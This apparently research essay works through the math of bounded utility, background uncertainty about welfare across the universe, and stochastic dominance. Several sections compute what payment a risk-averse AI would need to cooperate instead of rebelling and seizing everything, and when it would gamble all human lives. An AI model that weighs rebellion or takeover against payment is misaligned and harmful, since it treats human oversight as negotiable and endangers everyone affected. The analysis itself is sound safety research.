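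Now suppose the AI thinks that background welfare could be anywhere between −100 and 100, with every level equally likely. With no local payoff, its expected utility is 0.4975. A local payoff of one unit raises this to 0.5025, and a payoff of three units raises it to 0.5125. A 50% chance of three units therefore adds 0.0075, while a sure unit adds 0.005, so the AI takes the gamble. The first gain is 1.5 times the second, as it would be for a risk-neutral agent. Expected utility is a straight line for all local payoffs from −99 to 100.

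An extra unit makes no difference to this AI if the background is −60, because the total stays below zero, or if it is 60, because utility is already at the ceiling. The unit helps only if the background is near the sloping part of the curve. Three units can move the total up the slope from about three times as many background levels, so the AI values them about three times as much.

### Averaging over the background

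The same method works for any utility function u. Take a possible local payoff x and add it to each possible level of background welfare. Find the utility of each total, then average these utilities according to how likely each background level is. If B is the unknown background welfare and g is its probability density, the result is

v(x) = E[u(x + B)] = ∫ u(x + b) g(b) db

The ordinary formula then gives the expected utility of an option, with v in place of u and local payoffs in place of totals. The agent therefore treats local gambles as an agent with the utility function v would if there were no background. Keenan and Snow (2003), in *Locally Greater Vulnerability to Background Risk*, call v the "derived utility function". The calculation uses the same density g for every payoff, which is correct only if the background is independent of both the agent's choice and the gamble's outcome.

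The derived function is a smoothed copy of u, because its value at x is an average of u's values on either side of x. Similarly, a 30-day moving average of daily temperatures smooths out a cold weekend but still shows the winter. The bend in u also disappears if it is narrow compared with the spread of B.

### Why the density takes over

The slope of v measures how much the agent values a little more local payoff. It is the average of the slopes of u at all the totals the agent might be facing. Writing t for total welfare,

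v′(x) = E[u′(x + B)] = ∫ u′(t) g(t − x) dt

Suppose u has a floor and a ceiling, and does nearly all of its rising in a narrow band around some total c. Outside the band u′ is close to zero, so only totals near c contribute to the integral. If g hardly changes over a distance as short as the width of the band, we can treat it as a constant and take it outside:

v′(x) ≈ g(c − x) × (ceiling − floor)

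Only the utility function's position and total height remain, and the height is a constant that doesn't affect decisions. The only factor that varies with x is g(c − x), the probability density of the background level that would bring the total to c. Two agents with the same beliefs about the universe will therefore make almost the same choices if their utility curves rise in roughly the same place, even if one has a smooth S-shaped curve and the other has the ramp described above.

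The agent's attitude to risk follows the density as well. Its absolute risk aversion over local payoffs, −v″/v′, is approximately g′(c − x)/g(c − x), the proportional rate at which the density is changing. With c = 0, some common distributions give these results:

| Background distribution, centred on zero | Absolute risk aversion at a local payoff x above zero |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0, as long as x is within the range |
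| Normal, standard deviation σ | x/σ² |
| Laplace (an exponential decline on each side), scale λ | 1/λ |

With a Laplace background, the agent treats gains as a CARA agent with α = 1/λ would, even if its own utility function is very different from CARA.

This result also has an exact version, which does not require a narrow band. Differentiating v′ shows that −v″/v′ is a weighted average of g′/g, with weights u′(t)g(t − x). Any upper bound on g′/g is therefore also an upper bound on the agent's absolute risk aversion over local payoffs, however sharply u bends. This requires the averages to be finite, which they are not for some CARA agents.

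*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) uses the same ratio to study gambles with money. If someone's wealth has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of $1,557, the ratio is at most about 1/1,100 per dollar. The paper shows that this person should accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, as long as they prefer more money to less.

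If the bend is narrow, the agent's risk attitude comes from g. For the agent to be nearly risk-neutral, the local payoffs must also be small compared with the spread of the background, so that the density is nearly the same at every payoff on offer. Then v′ is nearly constant and v is nearly straight. Tarsney shows that, for a broad class of distributions, stretching the background brings the agent's ranking of any fixed set of options ever closer to a ranking by expected local payoff.

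Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, explain the effect by considering how likely each option is to bring total welfare up to a given threshold. If the density of the background is flat enough around that threshold, the option with the higher expected payoff is more likely to reach it, whatever the spread of its payoffs. An agent that cares only about reaching the threshold therefore compares expected payoffs, even though it would be extremely cautious if total welfare were already at the threshold.

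### A worked example

The normal curve is a convenient example because the average has a simple formula. Let u(W) = Φ(W), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most W. This function increases between bounds of 0 and 1, equals 0.5 at W = 0, and is convex below zero and concave above. Let B also be normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

To find v, let Z be a standard normal variable independent of B. For any given background, Φ(x + B) is the probability that Z is no greater than x + B. Averaging over the background gives the overall probability that Z − B is no greater than x. The difference Z − B is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 + σ², so

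v(x) = Φ(x/√(1 + σ²))

The uncertainty has stretched the curve sideways and done nothing else to it.

With σ = 0, a sure unit has an expected utility of 0.841 and a 50% chance of three units has 0.749, so the agent takes the sure unit. With σ = 100, the expected utilities are 0.50399 for the sure unit and 0.50598 for the gamble, so the agent gambles. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 in both cases. The table shows the gamble's gain over doing nothing divided by the sure unit's gain.

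| Standard deviation of the background (σ) | Gain from the gamble ÷ gain from the sure unit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 1.4998 |
| Risk-neutral agent, any σ | 1.5 |

The agent starts to gamble when σ, the spread of its uncertainty about the rest of the universe, reaches about 1.24. That is only slightly wider than the range of welfare over which its utility function bends, which in this example is about the size of one good life.

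### What the agent's cooperation costs

Forethought's argument for risk-averse AIs was that a small payment would be worth more to them than an even chance of everything. We can ask what happens to the price when the AI has the utility function Φ over total welfare. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of securing 1,000 units of welfare and otherwise yields nothing. Humans offer to add x units for certain if the AI cooperates. The AI is indifferent when

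v(x) = ½v(0) + ½v(1,000)

The table gives the solution for several values of σ, and for a prize of a million units as well.

| Standard deviation of the background (σ) | Price against a 50% chance of 1,000 units | Price against a 50% chance of 1,000,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 442 | 674 |
| 10,000 | 499 | 6,745 |
| 100,000 | 500 | About 67,000 |
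| Risk-neutral agent, any σ | 500 | 500,000 |

When the prize is much larger than the spread of the background, σ, the smallest guaranteed amount the AI would accept instead of a 50% chance at the prize is about two-thirds of σ and hardly depends on the prize. This amount is half the prize when the prize is much smaller than σ, as it would be for a risk-neutral agent. With σ = 100,000, the same AI is practically risk-neutral about a prize of a thousand units but still very cautious about a prize of a million.

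The AI demands a higher price if it doubts that humans will pay. If it is only 51% confident that they will keep their promise, its price for giving up a 50% chance of 1,000 units is 2.3 units at σ = 0, 233 at σ = 100 and 980 at σ = 100,000. The price at σ = 100,000 is 98% of the 1,000 units, the same share that a risk-neutral AI demands in Forethought's example.

An AI with background uncertainty can still be satisfied, but the amount it takes depends on the width of the background, which developers can't control. They might try to compensate by giving the AI a sharper curve. A curve ten times as sharp, u(W) = Φ(10W), reduces the amount from 0.67 units to 0.067 when there is no background uncertainty, but only from 67.452 to 67.449 when σ = 100.

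The size of a prize is therefore not enough to predict much about how a bounded agent will respond to it. Whether the ceiling matters for a future with 10^52 lives depends on how large 10^52 is compared with the agent's uncertainty about welfare in the rest of the universe.

### Why being near the ceiling does not restore caution

A high probability that the universe is full of happy beings would not by itself make the agent cautious again. Its utility would then be almost at the ceiling, so any option could add very little, but a choice between two options depends only on which adds more.

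Suppose the background in the normal example has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The agent's expected utility is then within 10^−23 of the ceiling. A sure gain of one unit adds about 7.4 × 10^−25 to expected utility, and a 50% chance of gaining three units adds about 10 × 10^−25, so the agent still gambles. Expected utility theory has no threshold below which differences stop counting, and multiplying every utility by 10^25 turns the gains into 7.4 and 10 without changing any decision.

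Because of the high mean, the gamble is now worth only 1.36 times as much as the sure unit. With a normal background of mean m, the agent's absolute risk aversion is (x + m)/(1 + σ²), which increases with the mean. But with σ = 100, the mean would have to be about 4,800, or 48 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, for the agent to take the sure unit. Greater uncertainty raises this threshold, because σ is squared in the formula. If the mean and the standard deviation both grow a thousandfold, risk aversion falls about a thousandfold.

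This remaining effect of the mean also depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, where the density changes faster and faster with distance from the centre. With a Laplace background of the same standard deviation, the agent's absolute risk aversion could never exceed about 0.014, however high the mean. Mu and colleagues' figures for money show a similar contrast. Suppose someone's wealth is normally distributed, with a mean of $100,000 and a floor at zero. The standard deviation would have to be $10,498 for Mu and colleagues' argument to guarantee that the gamble of winning $110 or losing $100 is worth taking. That is nearly seven times the figure for a Laplace distribution with no floor.

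A large background that the agent knows exactly moves the agent to another point on the same utility curve, whereas uncertainty about the background changes the curve's shape. A larger known background makes an agent with the logarithm or the S-shaped function less cautious, but it makes an agent with the normal curve more cautious, because that agent's absolute risk aversion at a known total W is W. At a known background of 10, one sure unit takes this agent more than 99.99% of the remaining way to the ceiling, while the gamble takes it at most half of the way on average. Uncertainty about the background can make the same agent nearly risk-neutral without increasing the expected amount of background welfare.

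Being near the ceiling can matter if the AI has goals besides welfare. Suppose the AI's total utility is Φ(W) minus a penalty of 0.01 if it breaks the law. With no background uncertainty, it would break the law to gain 1,000 units, because the gain would raise its utility by 0.5. With σ = 100,000, the same gain would raise its expected utility by only 0.004, so it would obey the law. The uncertainty makes the AI more willing to gamble with welfare but less willing to sacrifice its other goals for it. This helps only if those other goals are good and the background does not weaken them too.

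### Why background risk usually makes people more cautious

Economists have mostly studied background risk in people's finances, where they usually find that it makes people more risk-averse rather than less. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, consider a risk-averse person who faces an unfair independent background risk, one that loses money on average. They call the person "risk vulnerable" if such a risk always makes them more averse to other risks. This is equivalent to requiring that an unfair background risk never make an undesirable gamble desirable. They regard risk vulnerability as a natural restriction on utility functions, and show that a risk-vulnerable investor buys fewer risky assets when facing such a background risk.

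There is evidence that people behave this way. Keenan and Snow cite Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese's finding that people with riskier future earnings invest more cautiously, and other work suggesting that they buy more insurance.

For example, someone with logarithmic utility and exactly 100 units of wealth has an absolute risk aversion of 0.01. If an independent coin flip will add or remove 90 units, this rises to about 0.095. The person will end up with either 190 units or 10, and an extra unit matters 19 times as much to them at 10 as at 190. They therefore judge other gambles mainly by what would happen if the coin flip left them with 10.

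In general, an agent's absolute risk aversion in the presence of a background risk is a weighted average of its absolute risk aversion at each possible total, R(x + B), with marginal utility as the weight:

−v″(x)/v′(x) = E[u′(x + B) R(x + B)] / E[u′(x + B)]

If the agent is most cautious where extra welfare or wealth is most valuable to it, the average shifts towards caution. Bacon, Conte and Moffatt note in *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* that both field and laboratory studies find that people become more willing to take risks as they get richer, which fits this pattern.

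Risk aversion alone is not enough to produce the result. According to Gollier and Kimball (2018), in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk*, analyses of independent risks commonly run into paradoxes that disappear only with further restrictions on the utility function. For a small background risk that is fair, meaning that it averages zero, Gollier and Pratt found a simple test. The background makes the agent more risk-averse if and only if

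R″ − 2RR′ > 0

where R is the agent's absolute risk aversion without the background. The logarithm passes at every level of wealth, as do the other common power functions. *Higher-order risk vulnerability* (2017) reports that nearly all the familiar members of a wider family, the HARA functions, are risk vulnerable. For a CARA agent, R is constant, so the expression is zero and a small background changes nothing. For the normal curve, R equals W and the expression is −2W, so the curve fails the test everywhere above zero. That is why even a little background uncertainty makes the agent in the worked example less cautious.

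Some bounded utility functions pass the test. Above zero, the S-shaped function w/(1 + |w|) has R = 2/(1 + w), and the test gives 12/(1 + w)³, which is positive. A small background risk therefore makes an agent with this function more cautious, although a large enough one makes it nearly risk-neutral. In the next table, the agent's background welfare is uniformly distributed over the range shown and always averages 10. The final column compares the 50% chance of three units with the sure unit, as before.

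| Range of background welfare | Absolute risk aversion at a local payoff of zero | Gain from the gamble ÷ gain from the sure unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 10 | 0.18 | 1.29 |
| 5 to 15 | 0.23 | 1.25 |
| 1 to 19 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| −10 to 30 | 0.004 | 1.49 |
| −90 to 110 | 0.00002 | 1.50 |

As long as the whole range is above zero, this agent is like the person with insecure wealth. In the range from 1 to 19, marginal utility is 100 times as high at the bottom as at the top, so the agent's decisions are dominated by the worst cases, where it is also most risk-averse. Once the range extends well below zero, it includes totals at which the curve is convex and the agent is risk-seeking. Risk aversion is negative at those totals, so in the average it almost exactly cancels the risk aversion at totals above zero.

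The result from economics and the straightening effect are therefore compatible. A household's background risk, with poverty as the bad outcome, usually leaves it on the concave part of its utility curve. A utility function with a floor as well as a ceiling also has a convex part, and wide enough background uncertainty covers both parts. An AI with bounded utility might become more cautious if its only uncertainty were whether the universe contained a fairly large or a very large surplus of happiness. If it also took seriously the possibility that suffering outweighs happiness by a similar margin, it would be close to risk-neutral about any stakes that were small compared with that uncertainty.

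## What stochastic dominance requires of every attitude to risk

The bounded agents in these calculations all maximized expected utility, and most had curves that rose near the middle of the background distribution. But with enough background uncertainty of the right shape, almost every reasonable attitude to risk leads to the same choices about ordinary gambles. Few reasonable agents can then stay cautious about these gambles, even if they have stranger curves or don't maximize expected utility. The argument needs only one principle about risk, which is never to choose a stochastically dominated option.

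### Why almost every theory rejects dominated options

Tarsney illustrates the principle with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. The Tails ticket isn't better however the coin lands, because after heads it is worthless. But both tickets offer a 50% chance of at least $1, and only the Tails ticket offers any chance of $2. In general, option X stochastically dominates option Y if

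P(X ≥ t) ≥ P(Y ≥ t) for every level t, and P(X ≥ t) > P(Y ≥ t) for some t

where P(X ≥ t) is the probability that X yields at least t.

Suppose we changed the Tails ticket to pay its $2 on heads instead. Its owner would have the same chances as before, but the ticket would now pay at least as much as the Heads ticket on every toss. So someone who preferred the Heads ticket to the original Tails ticket would have to care which side of the coin pays, or else not want more money.

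An agent who maximizes expected utility never chooses a dominated option if their utility rises with welfare. Any increasing utility function can be pictured as a staircase with many small steps. An option's expected utility is then the height of each step times the probability of reaching it, added up over all the steps. If X gives at least as good a chance of reaching every step as Y does, its expected utility is at least as high, whatever the heights of the steps. Dominance therefore means that all such agents who prefer more welfare to less agree on which option is better, whatever their attitude to risk.

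The agreement extends beyond expected utility. Rank-dependent utility, which economists use, and the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility both let an agent adjust the probabilities as well as the payoffs. For example, an agent might count a chance p of reaching some level as only p². It would value a 50% chance of three units at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it would prefer one unit for sure, even though its utility is linear in welfare. This agent breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but a better chance of reaching any level still improves an option's score, so it never picks a dominated option. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, did allow dominated choices, and according to Tarsney, that is largely why a revised version replaced it.

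Without background uncertainty, stochastic dominance settles very few choices. Suppose the choice is between one unit for sure and a 50% chance of three. The sure option is more likely to yield at least one unit, and the gamble is more likely to yield at least three, so neither dominates.

### Noise that settles the ranking

Pomatto and colleagues proved that if X has a higher mean than Y, there is always some random noise B, independent of both, such that X + B dominates Y + B. A single B can make dominance rank all the options in a finite menu by their means, provided the payoffs aren't too extreme. If B has a finite mean, it can never make the option with the lower mean dominant. Adding further independent noise of any shape never undoes dominance.

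Caution still matters when the means are equal. Pomatto and colleagues show that if X and Y have the same mean but X has the lower variance, adding some independent noise to both will make every risk-averse agent prefer X.

The noise need not be enormous. In one example, a person is offered an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. Suppose their other finances follow a distribution that is 99% normal, with a standard deviation of $3,500, and 1% heavier-tailed, for an overall standard deviation of $3,525. If the heavy-tailed part is suitably chosen, accepting the gamble dominates refusing it. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, however much they dislike risk.

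### The Basic Gamble

Tarsney's central example, the Basic Gamble, has an equal chance of saving two lives or losing one. The alternative is to do nothing. The gamble can change whether total welfare reaches the equivalent of 1,000 good lives. It raises the total to at least 1,000 if it saves two lives and background welfare is between 998 and 1,000. It drops the total below 1,000 if it loses a life and background welfare is between 1,000 and 1,001. Since success and failure are equally likely, the gamble improves the chance of reaching 1,000 if background welfare is more likely to lie in the two-unit range just below 1,000 than in the one-unit range just above it.

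To dominate doing nothing, the gamble must pass this test at every level t:

∫ g(b) db from t − 2 to t > ∫ g(b) db from t to t + 1

where g is again the probability density of background welfare. The lower range is twice as wide as the upper one, and together they cover three units. The gamble therefore passes everywhere if the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over an interval of length 3. The lower range is then twice as wide and at least half as tall at every point, so it contains more probability.

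With a single-peaked background, the test is easy to pass above the peak, where the density is falling, and difficult far below it, where the density is rising. A Laplace density with scale λ rises there by a factor of e^(3/λ) over three units, which is less than 2 if λ is above 4.3. This condition is stricter than necessary, since computing the two integrals exactly shows that a scale of 2.1 is enough. A background only a few lives wide therefore requires everyone to take the gamble.

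With a normal background, the gamble always fails the test somewhere, however wide the background is, because the density changes by a larger and larger factor per unit as we move away from the centre. If the standard deviation is 1,000 lives, the gamble fails for totals about 480 or more standard deviations below the centre. It makes totals that low slightly more likely, though their probability has more than 50,000 zeros after the decimal point. An agent would refuse the gamble for this reason only if almost everything it cared about depended on such totals, but dominance requires every agent to agree. That is why Pomatto and colleagues need the 1% of heavier-tailed noise, and why Tarsney requires the background to have large tails, which limit how fast its density can change relative to its size.

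### A sufficient condition

The same reasoning works for any two options X and Y. Let D(x) be the probability that X yields a local payoff of at least x, minus the probability that Y does. Let U be the area between the graph of D and the x-axis where D is positive, and L the area where D is negative. For the Basic Gamble against doing nothing, D is −0.5 between −1 and 0, and 0.5 between 0 and 2, so L is 0.5 and U is 1. U − L always equals X's expected payoff minus Y's, which here is half a life.

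Now let r be the largest ratio between the background densities at any two points no further apart than the range of payoffs at stake. X dominates Y if

U/L > r

For the Basic Gamble, U/L is 2 and the range is 3, which gives the earlier condition. Tarsney first called this result the Upper Bound Theorem and renamed it the Sufficiency Theorem in the August 2020 version.

To prove it, start with the effect of choosing X instead of Y on the chance that total welfare reaches some level t:

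P(X + B ≥ t) − P(Y + B ≥ t) = ∫ D(t − b) g(b) db

Only the background levels b where D(t − b) is not zero matter, and they all lie in a window no wider than the range of payoffs. If m is the lowest density in that window, the highest is at most r × m. The positive part of D then adds at least m × U, and the negative part subtracts at most r × m × L. So if U is greater than r × L, X improves the chance of reaching t. The same argument works for every t.

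Any option with the higher expected payoff has U/L above 1. Stretching a large-tailed background brings r down towards 1, so enough stretching always makes that option dominant. Tarsney measures the spread of the background by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. If this is ten times the range of payoffs, r is about 1.15 for a Laplace background and about 1.22 for a Cauchy background, a bell-shaped distribution with much heavier tails. An upside about 22% larger than the downside is therefore enough in both cases.

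### How much caution remains

Tarsney shows how little uncertainty this takes by using a Laplace background with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of zero, which makes λ about 167. The gamble still has a 50% chance of costing one life, but it now saves two lives with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. A risk-neutral agent accepts the gamble if p is above 0.25, and the gamble dominates doing nothing if p is above 0.25226. So an agent that respects dominance can refuse this gamble when it raises expected welfare only if p is between 0.25 and 0.25226.

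Tarsney then raises the gain from two lives to 2,000. A risk-neutral agent now accepts if p is above 0.00025, but the gamble is dominant only if p is above 0.0030, which is 12 times as high.

We can derive both thresholds from the shape of the Laplace distribution. Well below its centre, the probability that the background falls short of a level t is proportional to e^(t/λ). If the gamble yields a local payoff x, the background only has to reach t − x, so the total falls short with a probability proportional to the expected value of e^(−x/λ). An agent that wants to make this expectation as small as possible is a CARA agent with α = 1/λ. When the possible gain is G lives, this agent accepts the gamble if

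p × (1 − e^(−G/λ)) > 0.5 × (e^(1/λ) − 1)

This is also the exact condition for dominance over doing nothing. With Tarsney's background, an agent may therefore be as cautious about this gamble as a CARA agent with α = 0.006 per life, but no more cautious than that. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Probability above which a risk-neutral agent accepts | Probability above which every agent must accept |
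| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25226 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.0266 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 10^52 | 5 × 10^(−53) | 0.0030 |

For small gains, the two thresholds are almost the same. Once the gain is much larger than the spread of the background, the dominance threshold stops falling, so no prize can make the gamble compulsory at a probability below 0.0030.

Heavier tails don't change the thresholds much. Tarsney repeats the calculation for a Cauchy background, again with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of zero, and finds thresholds of 0.25969 for two lives and 0.0095 for 2,000. These are slightly higher because the middle half of this Cauchy distribution is only about a third as wide as that of the earlier background.

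### A necessary condition

A threshold of this kind exists for every background, as another of Tarsney's theorems shows. He originally called it the Lower Bound Theorem and now calls it the Necessity Theorem. If X dominates Y, then

max D(x) > max ∫ D⁻(t − b) g(b) db

where D⁻ is the size of D where D is negative and zero elsewhere, and the maximum on the right is over all levels t. The left side is the most that X improves the chance of any local payoff. The right side is the most that X's downside reduces the chance of reaching any level of total welfare.

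At any level t, the upside of X raises the chance of reaching t by an average of the positive part of D, weighted by the background density. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so this increase is at most max D. If the downside lowers the chance of reaching some level by more than max D, the upside cannot make up for it at that level, so X does not dominate.

For the gamble with a possible gain of 2,000 lives, max D is p, the probability of the gain. The 50% chance of losing a life reduces the chance of reaching a total near the centre of the background by about 0.0015, so p must be above 0.0015 for the gamble to dominate. The theorem states only a necessary condition, and the exact threshold is twice as high. The Sufficiency Theorem doesn't help here, because it would require p to be about 40, and a probability can't exceed 1.

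The necessary condition does not depend on the size of the prize. If we multiply the prize by 1,000 and divide its probability by 1,000, the expected gain stays the same, but the left side falls by a factor of 1,000 while the right side does not change. If we keep doing this, the gamble must eventually stop being dominant. A wider background lowers the right side, so the gamble stays dominant at smaller probabilities, but for any finite width some probabilities are still too small.

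### Tiny chances of vast gains

Tarsney applies this to a choice between saving s lives for certain and taking a probability p of an astronomically large gain. The long shot can dominate only if p is above roughly s divided by the interquartile range of the background. If the range is 10^9 lives and the safe option saves 10, the threshold is about 10^(−8). Tarsney thinks the true range is at least 10^9, given how little we know about the number of beings in the universe and how well they live. The threshold is therefore at most about 10^(−9) for each life the safe option would save, and it could be far lower.

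Suppose a donor can either save 100 lives or reduce the risk of human extinction by 10^(−9), and that avoiding extinction might make 10^52 future lives possible. If the donor's uncertainty about total welfare in the rest of the universe has an interquartile range well above the equivalent of 10^11 lives, reducing the risk probably stochastically dominates saving the 100, and even a very cautious donor should do it. If the donor can reduce the risk by only 10^(−30), the range would have to be around 10^32 lives. With a much smaller range, the donor may save the 100 people, even though reducing the risk has an expected value of 10^22 lives.

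The threshold also offers some protection against Pascal's Mugging, a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet, promises an enormous reward tomorrow, and promises more if you hesitate. A risk-neutral agent can refuse only if its confidence in the promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. An agent that merely avoids dominated options can refuse however large the promise, as long as its confidence is below the threshold.

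Some people will still find a threshold of 10^(−9) much too low. Tarsney replies that the case for rejecting dominated options is far stronger than our intuitions about long shots, so if a long shot turns out to be dominant, we have discovered a good reason to take it. I think he is right about dominance. But someone who finds the conclusion incredible could also question the assumptions about the background, and independence is the most vulnerable of them. For example, whether insects are conscious affects both the good we do by helping them here and the amount of insect welfare elsewhere. In a choice about insects, the agent can therefore count only the background uncertainty that would remain if they knew whether insects are conscious.

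### What this means for a satiable AI

These results set a minimum price for the cooperation of an AI that cares only about total welfare. Take the earlier case in which the AI has a 50% chance of seizing everything and is 51% confident that humans will pay it to cooperate. With a Laplace background, rebellion stochastically dominates cooperation for any payment below λ × ln 51, or about 3.9λ. If the interquartile range is 10^9 lives, λ is about 7 × 10^8, and the payment must be worth at least 2.8 billion good lives. At $5,000 a life, that is about $14 trillion. Developers could not lower this price by giving the AI a sharper curve, or by making it rank-dependent, as long as it respected dominance. (A CARA agent with α above 1/λ is a special case, because every option then has an expected utility of minus infinity.)

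Such an AI would also have to gamble with everyone alive if the chance of success were high enough. Suppose it can either secure 8 billion good lives for certain or risk them all for a chance of an astronomical number. The gamble dominates if that chance is above 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is 8 billion. The table shows how both results depend on the width of the background.

| Interquartile range of the background (lives) | Minimum payment for cooperation (lives) | Chance of success above which the AI must risk 8 billion lives |
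| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^9 | 2.8 × 10^9 | 99.998% |
| 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.1% |
| 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 0.0011% |

With the narrowest of these backgrounds, an AI with bounded utility could turn down a gamble with even a 99% chance of success, so the bound could make a great difference. With the widest, every AI that respects stochastic dominance must accept a gamble with about a one in 90,000 chance of success. Bounded utility could still protect people from gambles at longer odds, but a powerful AI is most dangerous because of other gambles.

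### A requirement or the whole of rationality?

All of this uses dominance only as a minimum requirement. If the background has large tails and is wide compared with the payoffs at stake, an agent must rank most gambles almost exactly by their expected local payoff. The agent need not be fully risk-neutral, because it can still turn down some gambles that are only just favourable and many that depend on tiny chances of vast gains. Tarsney (2025) lists a later paper on the subject, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

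People who accept the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can add this result to them. The axioms allow any increasing utility function, but given the background, all these functions lead to nearly the same choices about ordinary gambles as maximizing expected welfare would. Welfare is the relevant scale because the local payoff and the background add up to the total on that scale.

Tarsney draws a much stronger conclusion, that dominance is all rationality requires, so an agent may choose any option that no alternative dominates. One argument for this is that dominance still works in some cases where expected value doesn't. In the St. Petersburg game, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if heads comes up on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. The expected payoff is infinite, so a risk-neutral agent would give up any finite amount to play.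 Dominance allows the agent to keep a sure 100 units. A version of the game that always pays one unit more also has an infinite expected payoff, but it dominates the original. This is a good argument against risk-neutrality, but it doesn't show that dominance is enough, because an agent with a bounded, increasing utility function can also keep the 100 units and prefers the improved game.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls the stronger claim absurd and suspects that academic incentives encouraged it, though he accepts dominance as a backup when expected values fail. His suspicion about incentives is not an argument against the claim. He also interprets Tarsney as saying that the merits of two options are undefined when neither dominates, but Tarsney's view is that the agent may then choose either.

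That permission causes trouble, however. Suppose an agent has one unit of welfare for sure and knows there is no background uncertainty. It may swap the unit for a 50% chance of three, since neither option dominates the other. It may then swap this chance for 0.9 units for sure, for the same reason. The agent has given up a tenth of a unit for nothing. No agent with a fixed, increasing utility function would make both swaps. Tarsney could reply that the agent should compare whole plans, because making no swaps dominates making both. But this requires the agent to consider its past and future choices as well as avoid dominated options in each choice.

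A wide background blocks this series of swaps, because the 50% chance of three units then dominates 0.9 units for sure. Dominance then leaves only a narrow range of gambles unsettled. Tarsney relies on such backgrounds to make the theory strict enough for ordinary life, and accepts that an agent alone in an otherwise empty universe would have much more freedom. An AI that maximizes a bounded utility function doesn't have that freedom even there, since its utility function settles every choice. The minimum the AI must be offered to cooperate follows merely from the requirement to respect dominance, so it holds even if Tarsney's stronger claim is false.

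## How uncertain we are about welfare in the rest of the universe

The wider an AI's probability distribution over welfare in the rest of the universe, the more it requires in return for cooperating and the longer the odds it must accept when gambling. Tarsney suggests 10^9 lives as a cautious minimum for the distribution's interquartile range, and his dominance results also require the distribution to have large tails. We can roughly check both assumptions against what astronomers know.

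### Counting the beings

Astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate how many detectable civilizations our galaxy contains. Tarsney adapts it to count all beings whose welfare matters. He multiplies the number of galaxies, stars per galaxy, populations of such beings per star, generations per population and individuals per generation. He then multiplies the result by average welfare to get total welfare.

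Only the first two factors are even roughly known, and only for the observable universe, which contains between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies and something like 10^22 stars or more. If one star in a trillion has a population, and each population adds up to 10^12 lives over its history, the total is 10^22 lives. If one star in a million has a population, the total is 10^28. A billion lives is negligible compared with either total.

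A billion looks low even if life exists only on Earth. Suppose 10^19 insects were alive at any given time during the past 400 million years, with a new generation every year. That is 4 × 10^27 insects. If each insect life counts as a millionth of a good human life, and we don't know whether insect lives were good or bad on the whole, the total could be off by about 4 × 10^21 good human lives in either direction. Someone who is sure that insects feel nothing will get a much smaller figure.

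### Beyond what we can see

We can see only the region from which light has had time to reach us. How far space extends beyond it depends on the curvature parameter, Ω_K. If Ω_K is negative, the universe is closed and has a finite volume but no edge, much as the surface of a sphere has a finite area but no edge. If Ω_K is zero (flat) or positive (open), the universe is infinite, assuming space has the simplest topology.

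Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of enormous expansion that flattened space. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2009), in *How flat can you get?*, give the approximate relation

|Ω_K| ≈ e^(−2N)

where N measures how long inflation had already lasted when the region we now see was stretched beyond the horizon of that time. Each unit of N is an expansion by a factor of e, or about 2.7. According to *Bayesian model comparison in cosmology with Population Monte Carlo* (2009), most inflationary scenarios imply a curvature of around 10^(−60). A closed universe that flat would have about 10^89 times the volume of the observable part.

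Observations also set a lower limit on the universe's size. *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size* (2011), by the same three cosmologists as *How flat can you get?*, concludes with 99% confidence that the universe contains more than 251 "Hubble spheres". Tarsney converts this to about 7.7 times the size of the observable universe. But the paper defines its spheres by the particle horizon, the edge of the observable universe, so the limit is about 251 times the size of the observable universe.

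### The astronomer's prior

To get a probability distribution over sizes, Tarsney borrows what Vardanyan and colleagues call the "astronomer's prior". If the universe is finite, this prior makes every value of |Ω_K| between 0 and 1 equally likely. The radius of curvature, a, is proportional to |Ω_K|^(−1/2), so |Ω_K| is proportional to a^(−2). The density of a is then proportional to the derivative of a^(−2), ignoring the sign:

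p(a) ∝ a^(−3)

The volume V is proportional to a³, so a is proportional to V^(1/3), and da/dV to V^(−2/3). Changing variables gives

p(V) ∝ (V^(1/3))^(−3) × V^(−2/3) = V^(−5/3)

The probability that the volume exceeds some large v therefore falls only as v^(−2/3). Making v a thousand times larger makes this probability only a hundred times smaller, and the expected volume is infinite. If welfare per galaxy does not shrink systematically as the number of galaxies grows, total welfare has the same kind of tail, which is much heavier than an exponential one. That is enough for the dominance results to apply.

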